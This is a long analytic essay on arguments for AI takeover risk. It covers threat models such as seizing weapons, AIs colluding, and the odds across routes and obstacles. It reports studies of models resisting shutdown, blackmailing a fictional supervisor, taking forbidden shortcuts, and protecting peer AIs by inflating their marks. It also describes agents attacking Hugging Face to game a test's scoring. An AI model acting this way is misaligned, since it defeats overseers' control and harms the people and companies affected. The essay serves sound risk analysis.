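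Unreliable AI does seem to discourage people from handing too much over to it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, normally gives its own staff. The best two scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six newer models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees either.

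Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, agrees that the gap between AI's capability and its reliability protects people from a takeover for now. But he doesn't expect the gap to last, and he worries that people will close it by rebuilding their work around AI, which a firm can't easily undo.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that an AI doesn't have to break out of its restrictions if people keep loosening them. People have good reason to do so, because an assistant that can send payments is more useful than one that can only draft them. Market pressure works against AI that makes visible mistakes, but it wouldn't stop people from using a misaligned AI that did excellent work until it was strong enough to stop cooperating. Such an AI would get more access than an honest but clumsy one.

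Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a firm can restrict even an employee it trusts completely, as banks do when they require two signatures. This is true, and it may be the most useful part of their case. But they also consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent, and they assume that AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people using AI. If that assumption is wrong, an AI might find holes in restrictions that looked sound to everyone who checked them.

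They predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. Hackenburg's finding that AI outperformed professional fundraisers doesn't refute this, because people often give to charity willingly. But the finding does make it harder to believe that people are near the limit of persuasion in general. A guard could also act against his interests without being persuaded to do so, if he wrongly thought that opening a door was harmless.

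### Who holds the weapons

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. Steckler (2026) discusses it in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, drawing on his experience commanding a US Army company with about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of this equipment, even if it had controlled the internet and the power grid.

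Steckler thinks an AI that wanted to defeat armies would have to do one or more of three things: capture existing weapons, build its own, or get political and military leaders to order their forces to stand down. He mostly discusses capturing weapons. The US military has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Its equipment is generally locked up, operated by people and disconnected from the internet. Even the drones that armies describe as AI-enabled mostly have human pilots, and someone has to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

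An AI could capture such an arsenal only after the military had replaced much of it with software-controlled machines. Steckler expects this replacement to be very slow. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns had made them obsolete, and the US nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

But military organisations can move fast when they are frightened. In the decade when those cavalrymen were still riding, the United States built an atomic bomb in about three years. Hill and Gerras (2024), writing for the US Army War College, expect that the armed forces will be unable to avoid giving AI real authority, and they urge the country to prepare by changing how it buys technology and by pursuing arms control. So far, spending on AI is small. In an interview with Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre put it at roughly 1%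 of the US defence budget. He also said that logistics constrain physical warfare much more than cyberwarfare, where he expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI.

The third method on Steckler's list is harder to dismiss with facts about equipment. People who carry out coups rarely command the whole army, so they need most soldiers to stay in their barracks while a few seize the important buildings. An AI that wrote the intelligence reports and passed on the orders might keep an army in its barracks without controlling any helicopters. Old-fashioned equipment gives some protection, because a commander can telephone her superior to check an order, but she will do so only if she thinks there is a reason to.

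Steckler argues convincingly that an AI that escaped from a company this year could not take over the US military's weapons, and that people would probably get years of warning before one could. The account is less convincing as a forecast, because it depends on governments remaining slow to do something their own officers are urging.

### Obstacles and routes

Steckler doesn't claim that any single obstacle is insurmountable. He argues that an AI would have to overcome so many that the worst scenarios are improbable. Suppose there are five obstacles, and the AI has an 80% chance of overcoming each, whatever happens with the others. Its chance of overcoming all five is

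0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

None of the obstacles looks very serious, but together they stop the AI two times out of three.

Defenders of the argument tend to count routes instead, since the classic version assumes, as Carlsmith notes, that there are many. Suppose there are ten routes to control, each with a 5% chance of working, again independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

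This time every route looks nearly hopeless, yet the AI has a 40% chance of having one that works.

Both calculations assume independence, and the answers change greatly without it:

| | Five obstacles, 80% each | Ten routes, 5% each |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 33% | 40% |
| All succeed or fail together | 80% | 5% |
| Failures (or successes) never coincide | 0% | 50% |

An AI that overcomes one obstacle is probably more likely to overcome the next. If it is clever enough to fool a company's security team, for example, it is probably clever enough to fool the auditors too. Arguments like Steckler's are therefore weaker than multiplying the separate probabilities suggests. But the same reasoning weakens the argument from many routes, because an AI that is less capable than its opponents feared will probably fail at hacking, bribery and weapons design alike.

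A real takeover attempt would have several possible routes, each with its own obstacles. If there were ten routes with five obstacles each, and the AI had a 50% chance of overcoming each obstacle, any particular route would work about 3% of the time, and at least one would work 27% of the time. If the chance at each obstacle were 80% instead, the chance that at least one route works would rise to 98%. Two people could therefore agree about the routes and obstacles, differ moderately about how good the AI would be at each task, and reach almost opposite conclusions.

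Obstacles that every route shares matter most. If every route requires the AI to stay unnoticed for a year, and it has a 20% chance of doing so, its total chance of taking control can't exceed 20%, however many routes there are. People who want to prevent a takeover therefore gain more from good detection than from blocking one route after another.

Extra routes also don't help an AI that can try only one, unless it can tell beforehand which will work. If ten routes each have a 5% chance of working and people would shut the AI down after one failed attempt, its chance of success is 5%, compared with about 40% if it could try all ten. Picking the right route beforehand takes foresight, so the limits on prediction matter more here than they first seemed to.

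Both sides can also argue unfairly without meaning to. Any detailed story of a takeover is improbable because it has many details, so a sceptic who refutes one story has not shown that takeover is unlikely. Nor does listing ten routes to takeover show that each has a 5% chance, because several may have almost none and some may be the same route under different names. Steckler's work on military equipment is valuable because it gives reasons for lowering the estimated probability of one important route, and most of the dispute lacks evidence of this kind.

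### Rival AIs

Other AIs could be an obstacle on nearly every route to control. If several AIs had about the same ability, one that tried to break into a bank or deceive a ministry would find others guarding its target. People would also have AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor even deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who are using AI.

At the moment no model has a large lead. According to Hong's November report, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. In October, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best model that anyone can download was only six or seven months behind the leaders in cybersecurity.

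Equal scores on a capability index don't guarantee a balance of power. One company may have far more chips on which to run its model, or a better model that it hasn't released. Equal ability also protects people only where defence is about as easy as attack. An equally capable defender is little help if it has to secure many weak points and the attacker needs only one.

The more serious worry is that the AIs might side with each other. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals in the eighteenth century, but they cooperated to divide Poland among themselves. Two misaligned AIs could have equally good reason to cooperate. Suppose each expects a tenth of the value of full control if it stays loyal to people, including any reward for exposing a plot. If the two would have a 50% chance of taking over together, and would then share control equally, each can expect a quarter of the value of full control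 by joining the other. People would find it hard to offer them more than that, although each AI would have to trust the other not to betray it.

A plot becomes riskier for the plotters as more AIs have to join it. If it needs ten AIs, and each has a 20% chance of exposing it, the chance that none does is only 11%, provided that they decide independently. If they are copies of one model, they might all make the same decision, and the chance that nobody exposes the plot would be 80%. Ten AIs from similar training might offer little more protection than ten copies. So having many AIs protects people much less than having AIs with different flaws, or even a single AI that people have good reason to trust.

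Rivalry between AIs is better at preventing any one of them from ruling the world than at keeping people in control. Two misaligned AIs could hold each other in check for decades while people had no say in what either did. A government that relied on one AI to keep out another would find it very hard to refuse the first one anything.

### Whether the gap will open

The near-tie between leading models fits a view that the economist Robin Hanson has defended since debating it with Yudkowsky in 2008. Hanson argued that progress comes mostly from many modest innovations in many places. A team that makes one usually gains more by trading with the rest of the world than by working alone, and others soon copy the innovation. AI might greatly speed up economic growth, but Hanson saw little reason to expect one small project to outpace everyone else combined.

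Those who expect a large gap in intelligence usually rely on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, shows how much this argument can assume. In one of Bostrom's models, an AI doubles its intelligence in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Rapid growth can stop even when it looks unstoppable. Thorstad recalls a famous model from 1960, which predicted that if the world's population kept growing in the same way, it would become infinite by 2026.

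Thorstad gives several reasons to expect AI progress to slow down too. Good ideas get harder to find, as they did in the semiconductor industry, where a given amount of research achieved only an eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971. A single bottleneck, such as the time it takes to build a chip factory, can hold up the whole process. Exponential increases in computing power have also produced only linear gains in chess ratings and at tasks such as weather prediction.

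Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) undermines the evidence from chess. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds of winning. The odds of winning are closer to what matters in a struggle for control, though neither scale is the correct one for intelligence.

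The paper nevertheless agrees with Thorstad that growth towards infinity is unlikely, adding that each trip around the loop takes time. An AI has to design its successor, and somebody or something has to train it, before the successor can do better. For capability to grow without limit by some date, this *generation time* would have to shrink towards zero fast enough to fit endless generations into a finite period. If it could never fall below one month, there would be at most 12 generations in a year.

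Twelve generations could still produce a large gain in capability. If each were twice as capable as the last, by whatever measure we choose, the twelfth would be about 4,000 times as capable as the AI that started the process. Forethought stresses that even a constant tenfold speedup would be dangerous, because a decade's progress would take only a year. A rival six months behind would then be behind by what used to be five years of progress. So the near-tie of 2026 might not last if one company automated its research before the others.

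*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives a broader reason for calm, which is that no self-reinforcing process on Earth has spiralled completely out of control in billions of years, because each has reached some limit. This is true, but the limit can be a long way off. The microbes that first filled the atmosphere with oxygen changed the conditions of life for everything else on the planet before they reached a limit.

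The evidence from 2026 supports parts of both views. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code and is improving quickly at other tasks. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of the time at its basic difficulty. This progress is very fast, though not an explosion, and several companies are moving at a similar pace, as Hanson expected. But Hong and colleagues observe that AI's effect on the economy seems to be growing more slowly than its test scores.

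Slow adoption has mixed effects on safety. An AI has less to capture while an army still relies on telephones and locked hangars. But a government that takes ten years to adopt new tools will be defending itself with AI that is ten years old. Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that people with AI will keep up with AI depends on those people having the latest systems and knowing how to use them. If capability rises quickly and adoption doesn't, the gap between the best AI and the institutions that might oppose it will widen, even if the leading companies stay level with one another.

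Thorstad's argument therefore most weakens the version in which a single AI goes from ordinary to unstoppable within days or weeks. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but it takes seriously the idea that self-improvement could bring dangerous changes within a short time. Thorstad says that without an intelligence explosion, defenders have to explain how a less powerful AI would get past rivals and institutions that had time to react.

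Even if progress spreads evenly among AI systems, as in Hanson's picture, it may not spread to people. A thousand AIs might remain closely matched while all of them pulled steadily ahead of every human institution. In that case, there would be no single runaway machine for anyone to notice.

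## What current AI systems show

No current AI could take control of a country, so experiments can't test the Success step directly. They can test Usefulness and Priority on a small scale. Researchers give a model an ordinary task and see whether it tries to stay switched on, gain access or acquire resources in order to finish it, even when people have told it not to.

The results are hard to interpret because a model might keep working after an order to stop for several reasons. It might have conflicting instructions, or it might be acting out a familiar story about a rebellious machine. Training that rewards finished tasks might have given it a habit of finishing them. Or it might have worked out that it can't finish if somebody switches it off, which is the reasoning the larger argument describes. The most useful experiments separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time.

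### Shutdown during a maths test

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and went on answering problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% once the researchers told it that the instruction took priority over all others.

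Google DeepMind's interpretability team then ran a similar test on its own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and described the results in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. It used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting any response except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply. The team ran each version 1,000 times:

| Instructions to the model | Complied immediately |
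|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown matters more than anything else | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with the last three versions. When Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the problems or at least save its work. Some failures were misunderstandings, in which the model did nothing because it took that to be the way to accept the shutdown. It also often wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

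This is good evidence against a survival drive. A model that valued its own existence would have had just as much reason to resist after submitting its answers, and more reason when it expected a newer model to replace it. But the Usefulness step does not depend on such a drive. Gemini reasoned about its maths problems much as Omohundro's robot would about chess.

In the online discussion of the results, a reader objected that the models recognised that shutdown would stop them from finishing, but gave more weight to explicit instructions. One of the investigators replied that a model might avoid shutdown because it would interrupt a particular task, or because training had given it a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. The investigator thought the first was enough to explain the results. The reader answered that the general tendency needs no separate cause, since a model that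 thought harder would recognise that the same reasoning applies to many more tasks.

The reasoning generalises, but whether a model acts on it depends on its other goals, and in these runs models given a clear instruction always followed it. The tasks were also short. Once Gemini had submitted its answers, staying switched on no longer helped with anything it had been asked to do. An agent with a five-year task would have a reason to avoid shutdown throughout, and the maths test can't show whether a clear instruction would still be enough to prevent that.

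### Orders that a model can check

The models in those tests are now old. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models that October. They took records of AI agents doing programming work, inserted an order to stop at various points and asked each model to respond. In the main experiment, the models could check a digital signature to see whether the order was genuine. Over 63,000 tests, they failed to stop 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers.

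The signature matters because an agent shouldn't obey everyone who tells it to stop. Biyani and colleagues also tried orders that the models had no way to check, and planted fake ones in files that the agents read while working. These are the results for the set of tasks with the most resistance:

| Model | Ignored a genuine order it could check | Ignored a genuine order it couldn't check | Obeyed a planted order |
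|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 looks fairly resistant to shutdown when the order lacks the signature, but the resistance disappears when the signature is included. This suggests that the resistance was mostly caution about strangers. Gemini has the opposite problem, since almost anyone could stop it. A single rate of "shutdown resistance" can therefore be misleading unless the model can verify who is giving the order.

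Suspicion that an order is fake doesn't explain every failure to stop. In the sessions with real developers, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed one order and then asked for a delay because it had finished its work but not submitted it. Models said that the task took priority in 12% to 26% of failures, depending on the set of tasks.

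Habit probably explains many of the other cases. When models couldn't check the order, 77% of those that failed to stop carried on without refusing or asking for a delay. Even when the signature was available, models gave no reason for about half of their failures on the first set of programming tasks. A model may have unstated reasons, but this behavior looks more like that of a system trained to produce the next programming step than one protecting its ability to act.

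These figures are much lower than Palisade's, but they don't show that models have improved by that much, because the tests are so different. In the two sets of programming tasks, the models responded to recorded histories, and nobody carried out the commands they proposed. The models had no long-term project of their own to protect.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether sixteen models would harm a company they worked for. In the best-known scenario, as Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 could read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

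Ambiguous instructions are a less convincing explanation when a model resorts to blackmail, because no reasonable reading of an office assistant's instructions includes it. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a LessWrong post, reports that some models blackmailed when the only pressure on them was the threat of replacement, and that explicit warnings in the instructions didn't reliably stop them. The post still argues that unclear instructions are the more likely cause of such behaviour in general.

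Role-play is a more serious possibility. The emails contain a deadline, a guilty secret and one obvious way to use it, so a model trained on thousands of thrillers can easily predict what happens next. *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, a guide for researchers, warns that hints and conflicting instructions in a test can produce striking behaviour that reveals little about a model's motives. Kutasov's finding that stories about well-behaved AIs made blackmail rarer also suggests that a model's idea of how AIs behave affects what it does. A model acting out the part of a scheming machine could still send a real threat from a real email account, but the threat may tell us little about whether the model worked out for itself that survival was useful.

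*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran two of Anthropic's published scenarios on newer models. In the corporate espionage scenario, every model clearly refused to pass confidential files to a competitor. In the blackmail scenario, the models either refused or ran out of space before finishing what appeared to be a refusal. The models may have learned better values, or they may have recognised a famous test. The paper concludes that a real test now needs harder, less widely known scenarios.

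*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence and isn't a probability. None of the studies scored highly on whether its findings would hold in real use, and the review suggests that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous behaviour realistically. It also notes that its sample probably included too many striking results, because studies that find nothing attract less attention.

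### When the permitted route is blocked

The most informative experiment for Usefulness and Priority used routine office problems instead of threats. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on a small budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without approval. The researchers varied the conditions, for example by forbidding or permitting the shortcut, and ran every combination three times.

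The models took the forbidden shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect. Models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the procedure was open and in 37 of 210 when it was blocked. When the procedure was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 took another team's credits and noted that the finance department could sort it out later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported that it was still short of credits.

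Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues compared how often models used two permitted shortcuts, one that helped with the task and one that didn't. Models used the helpful one about 8% of the time and the useless one less than 1%. This suggests that models choose means partly because those means are useful, which is an assumption of the argument. Neither a survival drive nor a general tendency to break rules would explain the difference.

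The order in which the models acted matters for Priority. The researchers judged that the model had clearly taken the shortcut to complete its task in 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of those it had tried the official procedure first. So these models usually acquired resources when they were stuck, not at the start. In the earlier comparison between cooperating and going rogue, blocking the permitted route makes cooperating almost worthless, so even a doubtful alternative is worth trying.

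Telling the models that success was critical made no difference, but this is only limited reassurance. The official procedure was open in those runs and nearly always worked, so the models had very little to gain by breaking the rules. The experiment did not test high stakes together with a blocked procedure.

Small changes also made models behave better. A follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three tasks where they had misbehaved most. When the procedure was blocked, they took the forbidden shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck.

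In March 2026, Hopman, Elstner and others also found very little misbehaviour when they gave agents in realistic settings opportunities to scheme to preserve themselves, gain resources or protect their goals. The rate of scheming was close to zero, except for Gemini 3 Pro, which schemed 3% of the time in one setting. The researchers could produce high rates by adding text that urged the model to be independent and pursue its goals, but similar text from real products rarely had this effect. Developers are therefore getting little scheming by accident at present, though a customer who wanted a more determined agent might add text that causes it.

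### Whether training for results makes it worse

If agents learn to seek power because it helps them succeed, training that rewards success should strengthen that tendency. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines this by comparing models trained in different ways. Its benchmark contains 76 tasks in which a model might, for example, propose to evade shutdown, copy itself or hide what it is doing. A second AI judges the responses.

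Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the benchmark to follow OLMo-3-7B-Think through its training. Its developers have published versions of this small open model from many stages. The share of responses that showed such reasoning was 25% after the model had learned from example answers and 38% after further training on which answers people prefer. The developers then used reinforcement learning, mainly on problems with answers a computer can check. The rate peaked at 46% early in this stage but fell to 12% by the end. In a larger version of the model, the rate fell from 36% to 22% between the first stage and the last.

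The fall counts against a simple version of the argument, in which more reward for success always leads to more power-seeking. The exact rates are less reliable. There were only 76 tasks, so each one changes the result by more than a percentage point, and two AI judges agreed on only 55% of responses at the peak. The researchers also limited the length of each response, so if the later versions reasoned for longer, the judge may have seen less of their decisions.

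Power is little use for solving a maths problem with a fixed answer. The version of the argument Amodei discusses is about training that includes tasks where power does help. Alparslan and colleagues show that reinforcement learning needn't encourage power-seeking, but they don't show what it does when power would earn a higher reward.

### Protecting other models

Models also do things that don't help with their assigned task. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) asked models to assess another AI or manage its files. The models learned about their past work with the other AI and could see that following their instructions would lead to its shutdown or deletion. Nobody told them to protect the other AI, but all eight models sometimes did, for instance by inflating its marks or interfering with the shutdown. The rate reached 99% in one case and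 was generally higher when the other AI had been cooperative.

One of the researchers, Dawn Song, told Fortune that the prompts didn't stress the importance of completing a goal (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026), which removes one common explanation for such results. Saving the other AI did nothing for the task, so the behaviour isn't a small-scale example of the Usefulness step. It fits the Wrong goals step better, since the models seem to have cared about something nobody had asked them to.

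A later replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed that models protected cooperative colleagues more, although some of the rates were very different from the original study's. It also tested a version in which the other AI was replaced by a human employee who would lose their job after a low mark. The models protected the human about as much, which makes loyalty among machines an unlikely explanation. They may have been too kind to a colleague in trouble, as a human manager might be.

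The replication gives mixed evidence on whether the behaviour comes from careful reasoning. In 99% of cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning mentioned the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification, so it hadn't just misunderstood them. But more time to reason made Kimi K2.5 misbehave less and Gemini 3 Flash misbehave more. In one family of models, smaller versions tended to misbehave more than larger ones.

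The replication also tested a close relative of the model that Alparslan studied. Its total rate of misbehaviour hardly changed over three stages of training, but the kind of misbehaviour did. The model became less likely to move the other AI's files to safety and more likely to behave well only when it thought someone was watching. A benchmark that measured only whether the model moved the files would have shown a large improvement.

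### Agents outside a laboratory story

The supervisor in Anthropic's emails was fictional, but in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and went far outside their permitted scope, mainly in the hope of getting their work passed.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Based on this reasoning, an AI system classified 97 agents as interested in how the test was scored or in direct access to the scoring system, 89 as interested in finding answers or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as more broadly interested in acquiring access or infrastructure that the agents could share. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

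This is the clearest case so far of AI agents pursuing general-purpose means on a large scale for a narrow end. Many of the agents had received, by mistake, tasks that couldn't be done in the required way, much like the models in *Instrumental Choices* whose official procedure was blocked. But these agents had more time and many other agents to help them, and they went much further. Some had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful.

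Ambiguous instructions can't explain much of this, because the agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside the task, and some wondered whether it was ethical. Training had evidently taught them to recognise misconduct. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to contact a real person because it considered the plan manipulative. But most agents with doubts carried on. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that other agents were already doing the same.

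The agents' treatment of one another fits poorly with a drive to survive. Some risked failing their tasks, or ended their own runs early, to get information for the others, sometimes under pressure from other agents. This is compatible with instrumental convergence when copies share a goal, but many of these agents had different tasks, and in their reasoning they often described helping the group as worthwhile for its own sake. Wijk and colleagues mention that earlier training to collaborate might have contributed, but they didn't investigate this.

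Such cooperation bears on whether AIs would expose each other's plots. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single research model, so this is weak evidence of what a rival company's AI would have done. Some agents also wrote that they had no way to report the problem. Giving them an easy way to report it might have helped, as it did for the Gemini models that were stuck.

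The investigation did not establish that the agents sought lasting control; they were trying to get a passing score. They tried to mislead the automated scoring system and get past security checks, but rarely wrote about deceiving people. An agent that planned to disempower anyone would have had far more reason to worry about human investigators. The incident therefore supports Usefulness and a limited form of Priority, in which agents that can't succeed by permitted means seek access and resources instead. It doesn't show that they would still have sought access or resources after passing.

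Wijk and colleagues didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Cotra still considered the incident serious enough that it helped motivate her takeover scenario.

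According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, OpenAI slowed its development of frontier models after the attack while it strengthened its safeguards. It also helped rally more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Google, behind an open letter warning that there was limited time to prepare for AI-powered cyberattacks far more widespread and sophisticated than those seen so far.

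## How probable the whole chain is

Someone can find each step of the argument fairly likely and still think the conclusion unlikely, because every step has to be true. In his 2021 report, Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming the earlier premises were true, and multiplied the estimates. The last column below shows how the overall probability would change if one premise were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same.

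| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Total if it were certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build highly capable AIs that plan and understand what power could do for them | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but look good enough to deploy | 40% | 12.8% |
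| 4. Some of them do seek power, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he left the figures for the separate premises as they were.

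These premises only partly match the six steps. The first covers Agency and a modest version of Gap. The third is mainly about Wrong goals, but it counts only systems that would seek power, so it also includes much of Usefulness. Thorstad points out that the leading arguments for both the third and fourth premises appeal to instrumental convergence, so anyone who doubts Usefulness should lower both probabilities. The fifth premise corresponds to Success. Priority has no separate probability but is part of the fourth premise, since an AI that did better by cooperating would have no reason to do a trillion dollars' worth of damage.

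The third and fifth premises have the lowest probabilities, and raising either to 100% would more than double the total. Raising each of the first five premises by ten percentage points brings the total to 12%, and lowering each by ten brings it to 1.8%. Using his own low and high guesses for the premises, Carlsmith got totals from about 1% to about 40%. He also reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

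### What has changed since 2021

The events of 2025 and 2026 have affected the first two premises most. AI agents have broken into a real company's systems, chatbots have beaten professionals at persuasion, and companies are competing to sell agents that can work alone for days. If we treat both premises as certain and keep the other estimates, including those for how hard AI is to align or stop, the total rises to 9.9%, nearly double the original.

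The other premises may not stay the same, though. Carlsmith put the third at only 40% partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress on alignment. If the systems he had in mind arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had much less time to make that progress. That would also leave four more decades before 2070 in which something could go wrong. But current models are easier to train into decent behaviour than many people expected, although that behaviour doesn't always carry over to new situations.

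The fourth premise requires damage on a scale that nothing so far has approached. The attack on Hugging Face was the right kind of event, but far too small. Carlsmith expected warnings like this, and one of his main reasons for doubting the fourth premise was that people might respond to them in time. OpenAI did slow down and strengthen its safeguards. But Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, doesn't think this is enough. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*.

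### Whether multiplying gives too low an answer

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks that Carlsmith's method produces low numbers for almost any subject. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he writes that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each stage a probability of something like 50%. Multiplying six such stages gives about 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%. Because Carlsmith's 5% falls between these figures, Soares suspects that it mostly reflects the number of stages.

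People can avoid this *multi-stage fallacy* by taking proper account of how each stage changes the odds of the next, but that is hard to do. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, controlling AI is very difficult, and each of three bad things has a 90% chance of happening. In the other it is easy, and each has a 10% chance. Each bad thing then has a 50% chance, and someone who simply multiplied would get 12.5%. But if the first one happens, we are probably in the difficult world, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If that happens too, the chance of the third is 89%. The correct total is

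0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 0.36

which is almost three times as high.

Soares's own figures for the six premises were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. For a three-premise version he got 77%, and he thought even that was probably too low.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do have many independent parts whose probabilities should be multiplied, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thought that when powerful AI arrives and how hard it is to align were largely separate questions, so learning the answer to one shouldn't much change your estimate of the other. He was more sympathetic to the objection when it came to the fourth and fifth premises, and had been considering whether a world with a trillion dollars of damage was more likely to end in full disempowerment than he had estimated.

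In the report, he had also tried a shorter version of the argument, with premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of premises didn't affect the result, because he had deliberately kept the figures in the two versions consistent and was used to thinking in terms of six premises.

*Superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of predicting events, provide better evidence. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of them about the same premises, and Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Their median figures for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. Some of this gap may arise because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' individual products. Still, the overall estimate is higher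 than the product, as Soares would expect.

Soares also recommends breaking survival into the conditions it requires, just as one would for catastrophe. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy and the research community is competent. If someone gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the probability of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive even if not all three hold, which is a fair reply to this list. But the exercise is useful because giving catastrophe a low probability means predicting survival very confidently. One reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* made the same point, that a 5% chance of catastrophe means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070.

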